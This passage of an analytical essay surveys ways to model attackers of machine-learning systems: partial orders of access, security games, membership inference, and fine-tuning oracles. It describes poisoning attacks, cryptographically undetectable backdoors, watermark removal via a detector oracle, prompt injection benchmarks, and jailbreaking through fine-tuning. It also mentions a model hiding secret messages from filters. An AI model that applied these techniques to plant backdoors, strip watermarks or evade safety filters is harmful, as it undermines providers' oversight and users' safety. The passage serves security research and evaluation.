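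The reply also requires a broader definition of capability than that of Biggio, Fumera and Roli, who define it as control over training and test data. Their definition leaves out an attacker who can only observe a model's outputs. But if observing outputs counts as a capability, so does downloading the weights, and since that also gives the attacker knowledge of the model, the axes aren't fully independent.

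A harder problem is that capability isn't really a single axis. A spammer may be able to poison a filter without ever seeing its decisions, while a customer of another service can send thousands of queries but can't alter the training data. Separating knowledge from capability isn't enough to determine which attacker can do more. Comparing them would require dividing capability into finer axes.

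## The case for a partial order of attackers

If capability splits into several axes, many pairs of attackers have no natural ranking, and one response is to leave those pairs unranked. A partial order ranks one attacker above another only when the first dominates the second. If neither dominates the other, the two are *incomparable*. If attacker A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C. Two attackers who dominate each other count as one.

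### Six attackers on one diagram

Suppose attackers of a closed model can have up to three things: the internal design documents, an account that returns text, and log-probabilities on that account. Because log-probabilities require an account, there are six possible kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Has | Directly below |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing | Document holder, plain customer |
| Document holder | Documents | Informed customer |
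| Plain customer | Account | Informed customer, log-probability customer |
| Informed customer | Documents and account | Full set |
| Log-probability customer | Account and log-probabilities | Full set |
| Full set | All three | Nobody |

A *Hasse diagram* is a picture of such a table. Each attacker is a dot, and a line runs up from one dot to another if the upper attacker dominates the lower and no other attacker lies between them. Here the outsider is at the bottom, with lines up to the document holder and the plain customer. One line leads up from the document holder and two from the plain customer, and all upward paths end at the full set. One attacker dominates another if an upward path leads from the lower dot to the higher one. No such path joins the document holder and the log-probability customer, so neither dominates the other.

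The six attackers form 15 pairs, and domination ranks 12 of them. The document holder is incomparable with both the plain customer and the log-probability customer, and the informed customer is incomparable with the log-probability customer. Placing all six on a single scale means ranking these three pairs anyway. Five orderings of the six are consistent with the 12 rankings, and the document holder is second from the bottom in two of them and fourth from the bottom in another. Nothing about the attackers favours one ordering over the rest, so part of any single ranking is arbitrary.

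Ranking attackers where possible lets people reuse results. A defence that withstands everything one attacker could do also withstands every attacker ranked below, and any attack that works for one attacker can be copied by those ranked above. But a result for an attacker who holds documents about the system implies nothing about a customer who can see log-probabilities, and a single scale would hide this.

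### Schemes with several coordinates

Researchers usually build a partial order by describing attackers with several coordinates. One attacker dominates another if it ranks at least as high on every coordinate.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker with four coordinates, whose initials spell FAIL: the *features* of the input that the attacker knows about, the learning *algorithm* the attacker can use to prepare the attack, the training *instances* the attacker has, and the attacker's *leverage*, meaning the features the attacker can change. The first three describe knowledge and the last describes capability. They also use the list to find gaps in other papers. For example, the paper on one well-known attack states clearly that the attacker knows the whole model but doesn't mention whether the attacker knows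 the features.

They then varied one coordinate at a time, partly with their own poisoning attack, StingRay. Its attacker wants one particular item misclassified and can add items to the training data, but can't choose their labels. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the attacker adds a few of the app's features to harmless apps that resemble it. If the developers label the altered apps harmless and train on them, the detector becomes more likely to pass the malicious one.

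With full knowledge, StingRay succeeded about half the time against the malware detector. Attackers who knew only 20% or 60% of the detector's features succeeded at most 12% of the time. Hiding features made much less difference for an image classifier, where an attacker who couldn't see the outer 66% of each image did about as well as one who knew everything. When leverage was limited, attackers who could change only some of an app's features did worse than those with no restriction, but attackers who could change only part of each image did better.

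This is fairly strong evidence against combining the coordinates into one score. A score needs fixed weights for coordinates such as leverage and knowledge of the features, and the right weights for the malware detector would be wrong for the image classifier.

The image result is also compatible with a partial order, even though the attacker with less leverage did better, because someone who can change a whole image can choose to leave part of it alone. Suciu and colleagues explain that restricting the changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous as a group, which helped the attack. The unrestricted attacker could have done the same, but StingRay wasn't written to. They also found a case where an attacker with 35,000 of the 50,000 training images could have done slightly better than one with all of them, and warn that success "may not be monotonic in terms of knowledge levels". That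 is true of the attack they ran, but it doesn't show that extra knowledge can hurt an attacker who is free to ignore it.

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) use five coordinates, which they call powers. The systems under attack watch a network's traffic for signs of an intruder.

| Power | Levels |
|---|---|
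| Training data | No access, read, write, or both |
| Features | No, partial or full knowledge |
| Detection model | No, partial or full knowledge |
| Feedback on the attacker's inputs | None, limited or unlimited |
| Manipulation | Changing real traffic, or changing the detector's features directly |

Levels of access to training data are themselves only partly ordered. An attacker who generates traffic that ends up in the training data has write access, but doesn't learn which features the detector uses. An attacker with read access might learn some of those features, but can't poison the data.

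In principle, the table allows 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 attackers. If changing features directly counts as the higher level of manipulation, about 76% of the possible pairs (17,604 of 23,220) are incomparable.

Two attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues describe are an example of such a pair. In one, the attacker knew some of the features that a network detector used, but had no access to the training data and got no feedback. Altering the contents of real traffic cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. In the other, researchers attacked the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser. They initially knew nothing about its features or model, but the detector came with the browser, so they could test as many web pages as they liked. They eventually disguised a page well enough to lower its malicious score from 0.99 to 0.45.

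Neither attacker dominates the other, and both succeeded. On the usual scale, the attacker with partial knowledge is gray-box and ranks above the Chrome attacker, who is black-box, even though the gray-box attacker never saw any answers.

### A separate diagram for each kind of information

The schemes so far leave the reader to judge which level of a coordinate is higher. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) try to prove which is higher for attacks on image classifiers. They represent everything an attacker knows or can look up as an *information extraction oracle*, which takes a query and returns information. One oracle might return the model's parameters and another its label for an image. An oracle can also count the queries left, so its definition can include a query budget.

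They define domination by what an attacker can work out from the answers:

- If an efficient algorithm can always compute oracle B's answer from oracle A's answer, A dominates B.
- If A returns the true value and B returns a set of candidates that includes it, A dominates B. When both return sets of candidates, the smaller set dominates a larger one that contains it.
- If the oracles return lists, A dominates B when something in A's list dominates each item in B's.

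An attacker who has two incomparable oracles simply gets both answers, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat the pair as a new, combined oracle.

They draw four Hasse diagrams, one for each kind of information.

*Model information.* This diagram is close to a three-by-three grid. One axis is what the model returns for a query (nothing, a label or the full scores), and the other is what the attacker knows about the architecture (nothing, a list of candidates or the exact design). The diagram omits the corner where the attacker has nothing and adds a position above all the others for an attacker who has the model's parameters. The resulting nine positions form 36 pairs, nine of which are incomparable. In one of those nine, one attacker knows only the exact architecture and the other gets only the full scores, which is nearly the same as the earlier pair of the document holder and the customer.

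*Data information.* The attacker may have the training data, other samples from the same distribution, or unrelated data. The diagram contains every combination of the three, ordered by inclusion. It treats the training data and the other samples as separate, so an attacker who has one doesn't count as having the other.

*Training information.* The complete training procedure is at the top. Below it are partial facts, such as which loss function the developers used, and the diagram could include any number of them.

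*Defence information.* Knowing the defence and its settings dominates knowing only the defence, which dominates having only a list of possible defences. Of the four diagrams, only this one is a straight line.

The proofs for the model diagram are short. The parameters dominate everything else by the simulation argument. The reverse doesn't hold in general, because many different sets of parameters could produce the same answers to any finite number of queries. Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. To show that labels don't dominate scores, Fenaux and Kerschbaum imagine two models that always choose the same label but give different scores for one image, so an attacker who sees only labels couldn't tell them apart.

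This definition is strict because A dominates B only if someone with A can recover B's answer *exactly*. Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge that attackers can often approximate a model's parameters from its answers. Two attackers who are far apart on the diagram may therefore be similar in practice.

A complete attacker has a position on each of the four diagrams and dominates another only if it is at least as high on all of them. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also place the oracles in a *security game*, a formal contest between attacker and defender. But their oracles only return information, so none of the diagrams covers an attacker who can change the model, as StingRay's attacker or a fine-tuning customer can.

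### When more access gives worse results

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, selected 20 for closer study, and compared the reported success rates. The results below are for undefended models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They come from papers published in 2022, so they are mainly of historical interest. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker prepares images that fool a surrogate model and hopes they also fool the target.

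| What the attacker had | Average success |
|---|---|
| Candidate architectures, training data and training procedure (best transfer attack) | 93.48% |
| Labels only | 99.49% |
| Scores only | 98.5% |
| Parameters, sometimes with data (four attacks) | About 96% to 100% |

Taken at face value, the attacker who saw only labels did better than the one who saw scores and three of the four who had the parameters. (Two of the paper's tables give different figures for one of those four, 95.56% and 98.56%, but both are below the label-only attacker's 99.49%.) This seems to conflict with domination, which implies that an attacker with more access can do at least as well as one with less.

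The figures can't really support that conclusion, because the papers attacked different models and limited the attackers in different ways. The best transfer attack could change each pixel by up to 10/256 of its range, and another by only 8/256. A third could rewrite pixels completely, but no more than 1,024 of them, and a fourth had no stated limit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum warn that this makes the comparison uneven and suspect that it explains part of the gap between the transfer attacks. The success rates also include images that the model would have got wrong anyway, about a quarter of the total for the models where they had a figure. And when nearly every attack succeeds more than 95% of the time, extra access can't add much.

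A better test gives both attackers the same target and the same limits. Suya, Suri and colleagues ran such a test in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. Both attackers had to make an image classifier output a particular wrong label within 100,000 queries. One saw only the model's top label, and the other also saw the model's confidence in that label. The attacker with more information still mostly lost.

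For the attacker who saw confidence, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a strong method that normally needs the scores for every class. Their version clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for this setting. But SignFlip, an existing attack that uses only labels, did better at most query counts. SignFlip keeps the wrong label as the top prediction throughout its search.

This doesn't contradict domination, because the attacker who sees confidence can run SignFlip too. Let V(A) be the success rate of the best attack that attacker A could possibly run, and m(A) the rate of the best attack that anyone has written specifically for A's kind of access. If A dominates B, then

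V(A) ≥ V(B) ≥ m(B)

m(A) can still be lower than m(B). If it is, researchers haven't yet worked out how to use A's extra information.

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers, published up to 2023, by four criteria: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much the target returns, how closely the attacker's own data matches the target's training data, and whether there is enough of that data to train a useful model. Half of the 24 cells in the resulting table are empty. Only one of the attacks was designed for targets that return confidence for just the top few labels, although the researchers think this is the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed service. Many more attacks were label-only, so SignFlip, which is one of them, seems to be the product of much more work than that one attack.

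They also report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that used every score succeeded almost every time. Attacks that use only the top label and its confidence probably succeed at a rate somewhere in between, but nobody had shown what that rate is.

I think a sceptic would be right that experiments can't refute domination, since its defenders can blame any awkward result on immature attacks. But this isn't a flaw, because someone with a label and a confidence score has the label by definition. Experiments are needed to measure how much the extra information helps, if at all. A partial order therefore shows that returning confidence scores can't make attackers weaker, but not whether removing them would be worth the inconvenience to customers.

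Comparing attackers with different access can also make a new attack look better than it is. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogate models. Its developers had compared it with the Square Attack, which uses none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then combined the Square Attack with the same four surrogates in a very simple way, trying a transfer attack first and using the Square Attack only on the images where that failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and the success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

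### Too many attackers to test

The obvious objection to a partial order is that it is impractical. If five coordinates produce 216 attackers, nobody will test a system against each one, whereas a three-label scale is at least usable.

However, testers don't have to test all 216. A defence that withstands one attacker also withstands every attacker below it in the order, so they only need to test the highest attackers that could realistically exist. Suppose a provider offers log-probabilities on one kind of account and fine-tuning on another, and nobody can hold both. Two tests then cover every customer, including those with only a plain account. If one person can open both accounts, or two customers can work together, the provider should instead run a single test against an attacker with both kinds of access, which covers everyone.

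As with white-box tests, this shortcut works only if the attacks are good, so testers should also try the best known attacks from lower in the diagram, such as SignFlip. This adds work, but these attacks already exist and the stronger attacker can run all of them.

Testers also have to decide which attackers are realistic. Apruzzese and colleagues do this for network detectors by ranking the levels of each power by feasibility. They accept that any attack is possible, but argue that some take so many resources that they will deter attackers. In the most realistic attacks, the intruder alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and can't reach the training data. They consider attacks that need full control over a commercial vendor's training data or model among the least realistic, because the intruder would have to break into the vendor first.

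Their ordering would need changes to suit a closed language model. Feedback is hard to get from a network detector because its alerts go to the administrators, and each query risks exposing the intruder, whereas a chatbot's customers see every answer. The coordinate can stay the same, but its realistic levels have to be worked out again for each kind of system, and probably whenever a provider changes what it offers.

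Language models also need more coordinates. All four schemes were written for classifiers, and none includes setting the temperature or adding a logit bias. The closest any of them comes to fine-tuning is write access to training data. Adding coordinates makes the diagram larger, but a new coordinate can remove an old ranking and can't reverse one. For example, a customer with log-probabilities dominates a customer without them. If the scheme gains a coordinate for fine-tuning and only the second customer can fine-tune, the two become incomparable. The second customer can't dominate the first, who still has the log-probabilities. With a weighted score, adding a term for fine-tuning could rank the second customer higher, depending on the weight chosen.

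## The case for defining attackers by the oracles they can call

A partial order can have a coordinate for every interface, but a threat model must still describe what each interface does. Cryptographers treat an interface as an *oracle*, which returns an answer to an input without revealing how it computed the answer. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume that every attacker knows the algorithm, so attackers differ mainly in which oracles they can call and when.

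If every attacker gets the design documents, the fine-tuning customer ranks above the document holder, because the customer has everything the document holder has, plus an account. However, this approach can't measure how much a secret document is worth, which a provider that keeps its designs secret might want to know.

The oracles are part of a security game. In *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, a *challenger* runs the system honestly, an attacker calls certain oracles, and a fixed rule decides whether the attacker has won. The system is secure if no attacker does more than negligibly better than guessing.

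### The encryption game

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. The usual test of privacy is the *indistinguishability game*. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, set it out roughly like this:

1. The challenger generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one.
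2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, x₀ and x₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin b, encrypts x₀ if b = 0 or x₁ if b = 1, and hands over the result, y.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The messages must have the same length because encryption doesn't hide length. The attacker's *advantage* is

Adv = 2 × Pr[the guess is correct] − 1

so guessing at random gives 0, being right 75% of the time gives 0.5, and always being right gives 1.

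There are three versions of the game, which differ only in when the attacker can call an oracle that decrypts messages.

| Attack | Decryption before seeing y | Decryption after seeing y |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext (CPA) | No | No |
| First chosen-ciphertext (CCA1) | Yes | No |
| Second chosen-ciphertext (CCA2) | Yes | Yes, except for y itself |

Even the weakest attacker can encrypt any message, because the encryption key is public. This defeats any scheme that always encrypts a message the same way, because the attacker can encrypt x₀ and x₁ and check which result matches y. CCA1 is also called a "lunchtime" attack, because the attacker's access is like being able to use a colleague's computer until the colleague comes back.

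Without the rule against decrypting y, every scheme would fail. Bellare and colleagues admit that the rule looks artificial, since anyone with a decryption oracle would presumably use it on the one message they wanted to read, but they point out that a similar situation arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a session key. They advise against taking the games too literally, since their purpose is to find schemes that designers can safely build into larger protocols. The distinctions did matter in practice, because Daniel Bleichenbacher had recently shown that a popular scheme, RSA PKCS #1, fails under CCA1, and had described a widely used protocol where this caused problems.

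### A pair that cannot be ranked

Some attackers don't need to read the message. In a sealed auction, a bidder who could turn a rival's encrypted bid into an encrypted bid for £1 more would win without learning the amount. An encryption scheme is *non-malleable* if attackers can't turn one ciphertext into another whose message is meaningfully related to the original message.

Two goals and three attacks make six notions of security. For each pair, Bellare and colleagues worked out whether a scheme that meets one notion must also meet the other:

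- For either goal, security under CCA2 implies security under CCA1, which implies security under CPA.
- Under any one of the attacks, non-malleability implies indistinguishability.
- Under CCA2, indistinguishability also implies non-malleability, so the two are equivalent, and together they imply the other four.
- Non-malleability under CPA doesn't imply indistinguishability under CCA1, or the reverse.

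The last of these is the only pair among the 15 in which neither notion implies the other. Bellare and colleagues proved this by altering a secure scheme in two ways.

In the first altered scheme, each ciphertext has two halves. The first encrypts the message and the second encrypts its complement, with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. The decryption program ignores the second half. Attackers can't read the message even if they could call the decryption oracle before receiving the ciphertext, but they can swap the halves to turn an encryption of 1010 into a valid encryption of 0101.

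The second scheme has a trap in its decryption program. The key generator picks two random strings, u and v, and publishes only u. Anyone who asks the program to decrypt a specially marked u gets v, and anyone who then asks it to decrypt a specially marked v gets the secret key. Two calls to the decryption oracle therefore break the scheme completely. Without the oracle, attackers have no way to learn v, and the scheme stays non-malleable. (A simpler version would return the secret key as soon as someone submitted u, but Bellare and colleagues couldn't prove that it remained non-malleable.)

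Nobody would use either scheme, but they show that "secure" means little until someone specifies both the attacker's goal and the oracles the attacker can call.

### Membership in the training data

*SoK*, the 2022 survey of privacy attacks by Salem and colleagues, applies the same method to machine learning. Its running example is a game that Yeom and colleagues published in 2018 for membership inference:

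1. The challenger draws a training set S of n records from a distribution D.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin b, then picks a record z from S if b = 0, or draws a new z from D if b = 1.
3. The challenger trains a model θ on S, using a training algorithm T.
4. The attacker receives T, D, n, θ and z, and guesses b.

The advantage is again twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. This attacker is white-box because step 4 gives it the model. In the black-box version, the challenger keeps θ and provides an oracle that returns θ(x), or perhaps only the top label, for any x the attacker sends. The attacker still knows T and D, so the two versions differ only in how the attacker can access θ.

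A game also has to specify who chooses z. If the challenger picks it at random, the result describes the risk to an average person. If the attacker chooses, it describes the worst case, such as a very unusual record that the model would probably get wrong unless it had trained on it. These risks can differ greatly. An attack that is always right about 1% of people and guesses randomly for everyone else is right 50.5% of the time overall, an advantage of only 0.01, even though its advantage against the 1% is 1. Salem and colleagues found several versions of the membership game in the literature, whose details differ in ways that can substantially alter the results.

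When a coin toss isn't the right comparison, they subtract the success rate G of someone who has no access to the model:

Adv = (Pr[the guess is correct] − G) / (1 − G)

If 90% of patients don't have a condition, anyone can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "no". An attack that is right 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5.

The survey has games for four other goals: filling in a record's missing attributes, learning statistics about the training data, telling which of two nearly identical datasets the developer used, and reconstructing records. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of the five goals, Salem and colleagues proved either that security against the first implies security against the second, or that it does not in general.

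### Backdoors and the people who look for them

Sometimes the defender is the one with limited access. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which would make tiny changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank's classifier would approve it.

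In their game, an inspector receives either an honestly trained classifier or one with a backdoor, and tries to tell which. The inspector may be limited to querying the classifier (black-box) or may see all its weights (white-box). The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient inspector can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount.

Their first backdoor uses a *digital signature*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. The checker overrides the classifier only if the signature is valid. A black-box inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the original and backdoored classifiers treat differently. Someone who reads the weights may notice the checker, but still can't trigger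 it.

The second backdoor works for certain simple networks whose first layer has random weights. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws those weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If certain lattice problems are hard to solve, no efficient inspector can tell these weights from weights drawn as agreed, even with the whole network and the training data.

The second backdoor is harder to detect but easier to steal. To trigger it, the company adds the same secret list of numbers to any input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover the list by subtraction and use it on other applications.

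| What the observer has | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the classifier | Can't detect it | Can't detect it |
| All the weights | May detect it | Can't detect it |
| Examples of altered inputs | Can't alter new ones | Can alter any input |

Goldwasser and colleagues call the two guarantees incomparable, and leave open whether a single backdoor could have both.

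These results limit what evaluators can conclude from the simulation argument for a white-to-black scale. Someone with the weights can run any query a customer could make, but may not be able to find the one query that matters. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

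The white-box result does not yet extend to commercial language models. It covers networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train the random weights. They also suspect that existing methods would detect backdoors made by poisoning the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

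Defenders may not need to detect a backdoor to stop it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the classifier on several noisy copies of each input and averaging the results, which requires only a few queries and no access to the weights. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A company that knew the noise level in advance could design a backdoor that needs a larger change. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three co-authors also studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them.

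### Watermarks and the detector

A *watermark* in generated text is a statistical pattern that the provider adds with a secret key when the model selects words. A detector can recognise the pattern later. The provider may want to let everyone use the detector, but that also gives an oracle to anyone who wants to remove the watermark. They can change a few words, run the detector, and repeat until it no longer finds the pattern.

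*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) studies watermarks that replace the random numbers behind the model's choices with a codeword. The codeword looks random to anyone without the key. The detector estimates the numbers from the text, and error correction lets it recognise the codeword even if someone has edited the text.

Earlier proofs for these codes covered only attackers who edit a text without looking at other watermarked texts or consulting the detector. Alrabiah and colleagues use an example from earlier work to show how little such proofs can guarantee. In it, a model watermarks its answers unless the prompt contains the watermark. An attacker who never sees a watermarked text can't exploit this, but one with two queries can ask for any text, paste the answer back in as a prompt, and get unmarked text without editing a word.

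They therefore define four kinds of robustness, according to the attacker's access.

| | No access to the detector | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Can request codewords | Secret-key adaptive robustness | Ideal security |
| Has the key that makes codewords | Public-key adaptive robustness | CCA security |

The last name comes from chosen-ciphertext attacks on encryption, because a detector works much like a decryption oracle. For the two definitions without a detector, Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a code can survive changes to almost half of its symbols. If the code must also carry a one-bit message, the limit is just under a quarter. They then show how to convert such codes into ones that meet the stronger definitions, although the public-key versions tolerate fewer changes.

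The proofs cover attackers who replace symbols, but not attackers who insert or delete them. This gap matters for text because anyone can cut a sentence. Other papers also study *adaptive* attackers, who choose each step after seeing earlier results. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) proves that one earlier watermark withstands users who adapt their prompts, and *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) considers forgers with white-box access to the detector. A game makes clear that this access is to the detector and not to the language model, which is easy to miss when the attacker is only labeled "white-box".

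### Fine-tuning as an oracle

A closed model's interface can be written as a list of oracles in the same way. Let θ₀ be the provider's original model. A customer with an ordinary account and the fine-tuning endpoint has two oracles:

Query(i, x) returns an answer from model θᵢ to the prompt x

Tune(i, D, s) trains θᵢ on data D with settings s, stores the result as a new model θⱼ, and returns j and the training losses

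The challenger can reject data that fails a filter, or stop after a fixed number of training jobs.

Each successful call to Tune creates a new target, unlike calls to the oracles in the encryption game. A decryption oracle leaves the secret key unchanged no matter how many queries it answers. After three successful calls to Tune, there are four models, and the attacker can query or further train any of them.

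Cryptographers study *related-key attacks*, in which the attacker gets answers computed with altered versions of the secret key. But those alterations are usually simple, such as flipping chosen bits. The effect of a training job on a language model's behaviour is much harder to predict.

The rule for winning must therefore specify which model the attacker has to make misbehave. If only θ₀ counts, Tune helps the attacker only by revealing information about θ₀, for example through the losses. If every model counts, the attacker can win trivially by uploading a document full of dangerous instructions, training the model on it, and asking for the instructions back.

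The game could rule this out, much as the encryption game rules out decrypting y. But it shouldn't exclude every harmful answer from a model the attacker has trained. If an attacker uploads a few examples of an assistant that never refuses, and then gets instructions they didn't have before, that should count as a win. The rule would have to depend on whether the attacker already had the information, which is difficult to check automatically.

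The closest existing game is probably the one that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI systems in general. Training takes place in rounds, and fine-tuning is one kind of round. A set of flags determines whether the attacker can add training data in a given round, see the model after that round, query the finished model, or supply extra context along with the prompt. A separate condition excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

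The full game doesn't quite describe a fine-tuning customer, because its attacker can query the model only after the last round of training. A customer can query a model, choose new training data based on the answers, and query again. Letting the attacker see the model between rounds would allow this, but it would also reveal the weights. The game also has no training losses and allows only one model at a time. Adding Query and Tune oracles would fill these gaps, although someone would still have to decide which wins count as trivial.

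### No key to lengthen

Encryption schemes have a *security parameter* k, usually related to the length of the key. An advantage is *negligible* if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other inverse power of k. If attackers get faster computers, designers can choose a larger k.

Language models have no such setting. Developers can make a model larger or give it more safety training, but there is no proof that either makes attacks harder at anything like this rate. The results on backdoors and watermarks do have a security parameter, but it belongs to the cryptography added to the model.

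Proponents of security games can reply with numerical bounds, such as a claim that no attacker with 100 queries and a day of computing wins more than 1% of the time. Salem and colleagues use this kind of quantitative approach to relate privacy risks to one another. A bound like this must state the attacker's budget. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, and one with 1,000 almost always does.

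Showing that the claim is true is much harder, because that requires an upper bound on the attacker's success, and running attacks gives only a lower bound. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that has gone unsolved for decades, but nobody has a comparable proof for jailbreaks.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) suggests a partial substitute, which is to give an oracle to the tester instead of the attacker. The oracle takes a prompt and a method of picking tokens, then searches the model's possible answers for harmful ones. With enough computing, it either finds a jailbreak or provides evidence that the search was thorough. This comes closer to a maximum than trying a handful of known attacks, but it covers only one prompt at a time, and the tester still needs a way to recognise harm.

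### Deciding who has won

The challenger in the encryption game only has to compare two bits. In a jailbreak game, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Villa and colleagues write this judgement as a condition φ, which holds when an answer is correct, useful and harmless. Their attacker wins by getting an answer for which φ fails, and has an advantage of

Adv = Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − p)

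where 1 − p is the failure rate allowed when nobody is attacking. If that rate is 2% and the attacker wins 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.28.

Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable". To measure this advantage, evaluators would have to replace φ with a human judge or a classifier, and the result would depend on the replacement. The definition of harm also matters in theory. Villa and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that no efficient filter can catch every harmful answer. The proof constructs a model that hides secret messages in innocent-looking text, and a judge who can read the messages and counts them as harmful. Villa and colleagues object that such a model would violate their requirement that a system behave properly when nobody is attacking it.

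Other researchers have defined the attacker's goal narrowly enough for a program to check. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that can use tools. The attacker controls a document or a tool's output, but not the user's request. In three separate games, the attacker tries to make the agent follow an instruction in a document, reveal another customer's secret, or propose a forbidden action. Each secret or forbidden action has a unique marker, and the attacker wins if the marker appears in the agent's output. The attacker's advantage is the share of attacked runs in which the marker appears, minus the share in matching runs without an attack.

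With a rule this exact, it's possible to prove a little about defences. A warning in the prompt leaves the marker where the model can read it, so whether the model repeats it is a matter of probability. If a filter removes the marker, the model can produce it only by inventing it. Suppose the filter misses a fraction q of attacks. The model then produces the marker with probability a if the marker got through, and with probability at most d if it didn't. If a final check misses a fraction r of the forbidden actions that the agent proposes, the chance that one goes ahead is at most

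r × (q × a + (1 − q) × d)

For example, with q = 5%, a = 40%, d = 0.1% and r = 10%, the result is about 0.2%. The value of q does not depend on any property of the language model, so developers can improve the filter without first understanding the model.

Alpay and Alpay caution that a marker in the output proves the agent is insecure, but its absence doesn't prove the agent is secure, because the agent could paraphrase a secret without using the marker. The two models they tested are also very small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

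*SecPO* (2026), which deals with *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), avoids defining harm altogether. Write x_inj for an input with an injection and x_clean for the same input without it. An ideal model would satisfy

π(· | x_inj) = π(· | x_clean)

where π is the probability of each possible answer. In other words, the injection would make no difference. (The paper calls this ideal model an "oracle", but it isn't something an attacker can call.) The definition works because every injected input has a clean version to compare it with. It wouldn't work for jailbreaks, where the user's own request is the attack and removing it leaves nothing to answer.

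### Oracles missing from the game

A guarantee covers only the oracles that the game includes. The encryption scheme with the trap, for example, is non-malleable only until an attacker gets a decryption oracle. Similarly, the findings of *SoK*, the 2026 survey of jailbreaks, don't show that a model is safe if its provider offers fine-tuning or prefilling, since the survey leaves both out.

Providers can also create oracles without meaning to. If a service takes longer to refuse some requests than others, an attacker may learn from the delay which filter caught a request. A game that returns only the text of the answer would omit this timing information, and a proof based on it would be valid but describe a safer service than the one customers use.

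The defenders' best reply is that such omissions are easier to find in a game than in a label. An evaluator can check the provider's interface reference for endpoints that are missing from the game's list of oracles, but the word "black-box" provides no list to check against. This check won't catch accidental oracles such as response times, and evaluators must repeat it whenever the provider adds an endpoint.

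## The case for a few named access levels

A list of oracles that needs constant checking is awkward to put in a contract or a law. People who work on AI governance have mostly wanted a handful of named levels that a company can promise and a regulator can check. They were asking how much access a provider should give to people it has some reason to trust, such as auditors, and they considered attackers mainly because a trusted person might turn out to be one.

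### From release to access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer lets people use the system at arm's length, preferably through a cloud service, and controls what they can do with it. The controls should stop users from doing harm with the system and from escaping the controls by modifying or reproducing it. These two purposes call for different defences, since a filter that blocks dangerous answers does not stop someone from using harmless answers to rebuild the model.

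*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six kinds of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. This is another single scale, but it ranks a developer's decisions about releasing a whole system and has no separate level for a cloud customer who can fine-tune the model.

*Beyond Release* (2025) adds that releasing an AI system doesn't mean people can use it, because access also depends on resourcing, usability and utility. For instance, downloadable weights are of little use to someone who can't afford the hardware to run them.

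Providers can also give different people different access to the same model. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) therefore separates which part of the model a provider offers, what someone may do with it, and which group may do it. The paper treats existing taxonomies as provisional because future models may allow new kinds of access.

### What researchers and auditors need

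For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the access their work required and checked how often published papers relied on each kind of access. They sorted access into five categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Collecting answers, seeing logits or probabilities, choosing the sampling algorithm |
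| Fine-tuning | Training on examples, with a custom loss function, or by reinforcement learning |
| Inspecting | Viewing parameters, activations or gradients |
| Modifying | Changing parameters or activations |
| Meta | Training data, snapshots from training, families of related models, design information |

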